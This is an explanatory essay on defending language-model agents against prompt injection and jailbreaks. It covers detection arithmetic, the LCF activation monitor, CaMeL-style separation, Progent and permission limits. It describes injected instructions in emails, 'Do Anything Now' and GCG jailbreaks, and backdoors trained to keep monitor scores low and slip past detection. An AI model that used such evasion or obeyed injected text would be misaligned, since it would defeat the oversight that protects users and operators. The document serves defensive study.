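Many attackers reuse attacks that work. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) wrote that the first automatic signature systems were highly successful because every copy of a worm carried nearly the same content. They also warned that attackers would have a reason to evade such systems once many people used them.

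There is less evidence about attacks on language models. SoftwareSeni's *Prompt Injection in Production* reports that Unit 42 found 22 techniques for indirect injection in real use in March 2026, and that one broad type, social engineering, accounted for 85%. This suggests that attackers favour a few approaches. But social engineering can take many forms, so a rule that detects one form may miss others.

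The value of rules depends on how much attackers reuse. Let *u* be the share of attacks that use known techniques, *k* the detection rate for those attacks, and *m* the detection rate for the rest. Then

overall detection rate = uk + (1 − u)m.

If 80% of attacks use known techniques, and the detector catches 95% of those and 5% of the others, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, or 77%. The rate falls quickly as reuse falls:

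| Attacks using known techniques | Attacks caught | Share of missed attacks that use new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 83% |
| 60% | 59% | 93% |
| 40% | 41% | 97% |
| 20% | 23% | 99% |

If 80% of attacks reuse known techniques, perfect rules for those techniques would raise the overall detection rate only to 81%. Effective rules may also reduce reuse, since attackers who keep failing have a reason to try other techniques, and this shift is one cause of drift.

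Even the 77% may overstate the protection. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 attacks use known techniques and 200 use new ones, and that the model on its own resists 99% of the known attacks but only 90% of the new ones. Without a detector, 8 known attacks and 20 new ones would succeed. With the detector, the expected number of successes falls from 28 to about 19. The detector catches 77% of attacks but prevents only 31% of the successful ones, because the model would have resisted most of the attacks it catches.

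Rules also slow down attackers, who have to find a new technique or hide an old one. This may be enough to stop people who only copy published attacks.

One alert can expose other attacks that the detector missed. If the detector catches only 5% of attempts with a new technique, and its errors are independent, 14 attempts have about a 51% chance of raising at least one alert. An analyst can then search the logs for the same sender, hidden passage or destination address. Meiri (2026) similarly argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly probe guardrails before an attack, so detecting the probes can help stop it. Meiri writes for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI. Using alerts this way works less well if the attacker uses many accounts or practises on a private copy of the system.

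### Monitors that learn only normal behaviour

A monitor can also learn what normal use looks like and flag anything that differs. Such a monitor needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch techniques that no red team has found.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look for unusual activity inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The monitor, called LCF, works as follows:

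1. Run 200 harmless requests through the model and record how each number changes from one layer to the next.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each change.
3. For a new request, measure how unusual the changes are at each layer.
4. Combine the layers' scores, allowing for layers whose scores tend to rise together.
5. If the result exceeds a threshold, return a safe standard reply before the model writes anything.

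The score for one layer is

s = √(sum of ((change − mean) / standard deviation)²).

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first normally changes by 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second by 5, with a standard deviation of 2. If a request changes them by 1.5 and 7, the first change is five standard deviations from normal and the second is one, so the score is √(25 + 1), or about 5.1. The first difference, 0.5, adds more to the score than the second, 2, because the first number's change usually varies much less.

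Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the models:

| Attack | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 92% to 100% |
| Softer role-play | 62% to 100% |
| Automatically generated GCG jailbreaks | 65.5% to 99% |
| Written instructions injected into emails or coding questions | 100% |
| Malicious code injected into emails | 100% |
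| Malicious code injected into coding questions | 43% to 100% |

The last two rows show the main weakness of looking for unusual content. Code stands out in an email but looks normal in a coding question, where LCF missed more than half of the attacks on one model.

LCF also did well against backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone trains into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of these attacks got past it, depending on the model. These averages leave out one backdoor on each of two models, because those models misbehaved even without the trigger. Including those backdoors raises the two models' averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

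The monitor adds less than 0.1% to the running time, but it raises too many false alarms to block traffic on its own. It flagged 12% to 16% of harmless inputs in the backdoor tests and up to 22% in the jailbreak tests. In the system with a million requests a day, even 12% would mean 120,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, and 200 examples are too few to set a very strict one.

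LCF is therefore better suited to choosing which requests a second detector should check. The operator has to supply harmless examples from the application, since general examples did not work for email or coding. Like a linear probe, LCF needs access to the model's internal activations.

An attacker can adapt to LCF too. Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep the LCF score low. With the strongest version of this training, 76.5% of attacks using one kind of backdoor got through, compared with 16.5% and 4.0% for the other two kinds tested. They have not tested jailbreaks or prompt injections that adapt to LCF.

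### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL is an agent design meant to keep the system safe even when no detector recognises the attack. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this pattern as having one model that plans and requests tool calls without ever reading untrusted data, and a second that reads the data but cannot call tools.

For the invoice email, such a system would work like this:

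1. The planning model reads the employee's request and writes a short program to fetch the customer's message, summarise it and show the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The second model reads the email and returns a summary.
4. The software labels the summary as coming from the email and checks that label before any tool call uses it.

The hidden text can still spoil the summary, but it cannot make the agent forward invoices, because the program has no step that sends email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls such designs "plan-then-execute" agents, since they fix the plan before reading untrusted content.

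A system that uses separation still needs rules. If the employee asks the agent to send an invoice to the address in the customer's message, the plan includes sending an email, and the attacker may control the address. The software records that the address came from an untrusted email, but a rule has to determine whether to allow the outgoing email, block it or ask the employee.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the kinds of injection it was designed to stop were successful. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Developers also have to rebuild existing agents to use it.

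CaMeL protects only the routes that its software tracks. The CaMeL paper demonstrates side channels that can leak information without passing the checks. The design is also less suited to tasks that an agent cannot fully plan in advance, such as when an employee tells it to do whatever an email asks.

Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, is easier to add to an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but their adaptive attack used only one handwritten template, and a more thorough attacker might do better.

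### Limiting the damage

When an attack gets past every detector, the agent's permissions determine how much harm the attack can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter limit than David C's: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The company could apply this principle by blocking the support agent from sending email whenever it reads a customer's message. If that would make the agent useless, the company can still restrict which invoices it can look up. An agent with access to 10,000 customers' invoices could leak them all after one successful injection. If the mailbox software instead limits the agent to the invoices of the customer whose message is open, the same injection could expose only that customer's invoices. This limit holds whatever injection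 technique the attacker uses, but only if the software identifies the customer correctly.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, and at least six involved excessive permissions. The researchers chose these attacks and analysed them after they happened, so the figures don't show how many future attacks tighter permissions would prevent. They also acknowledge that the right permissions are hard to set, because an agent's task can change with each request.

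The 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks from OWASP (2026), strongly emphasises containment. In a passage quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it advises developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Excessive agency, which includes giving an agent too many tools or permissions, rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) lists OWASP's remedies: fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions.

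Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten mainly because practitioners voted for it. It would have missed the list on the incident data alone, which came from 7,714 public records. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones become public. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed or reported injections, so it is weak evidence that current defences work.

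Limiting a model's permissions does little against a jailbreak that produces a harmful reply, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model needs no tools to write such a reply, so an operator who cannot retrain it still depends mostly on classifiers that screen prompts and replies.
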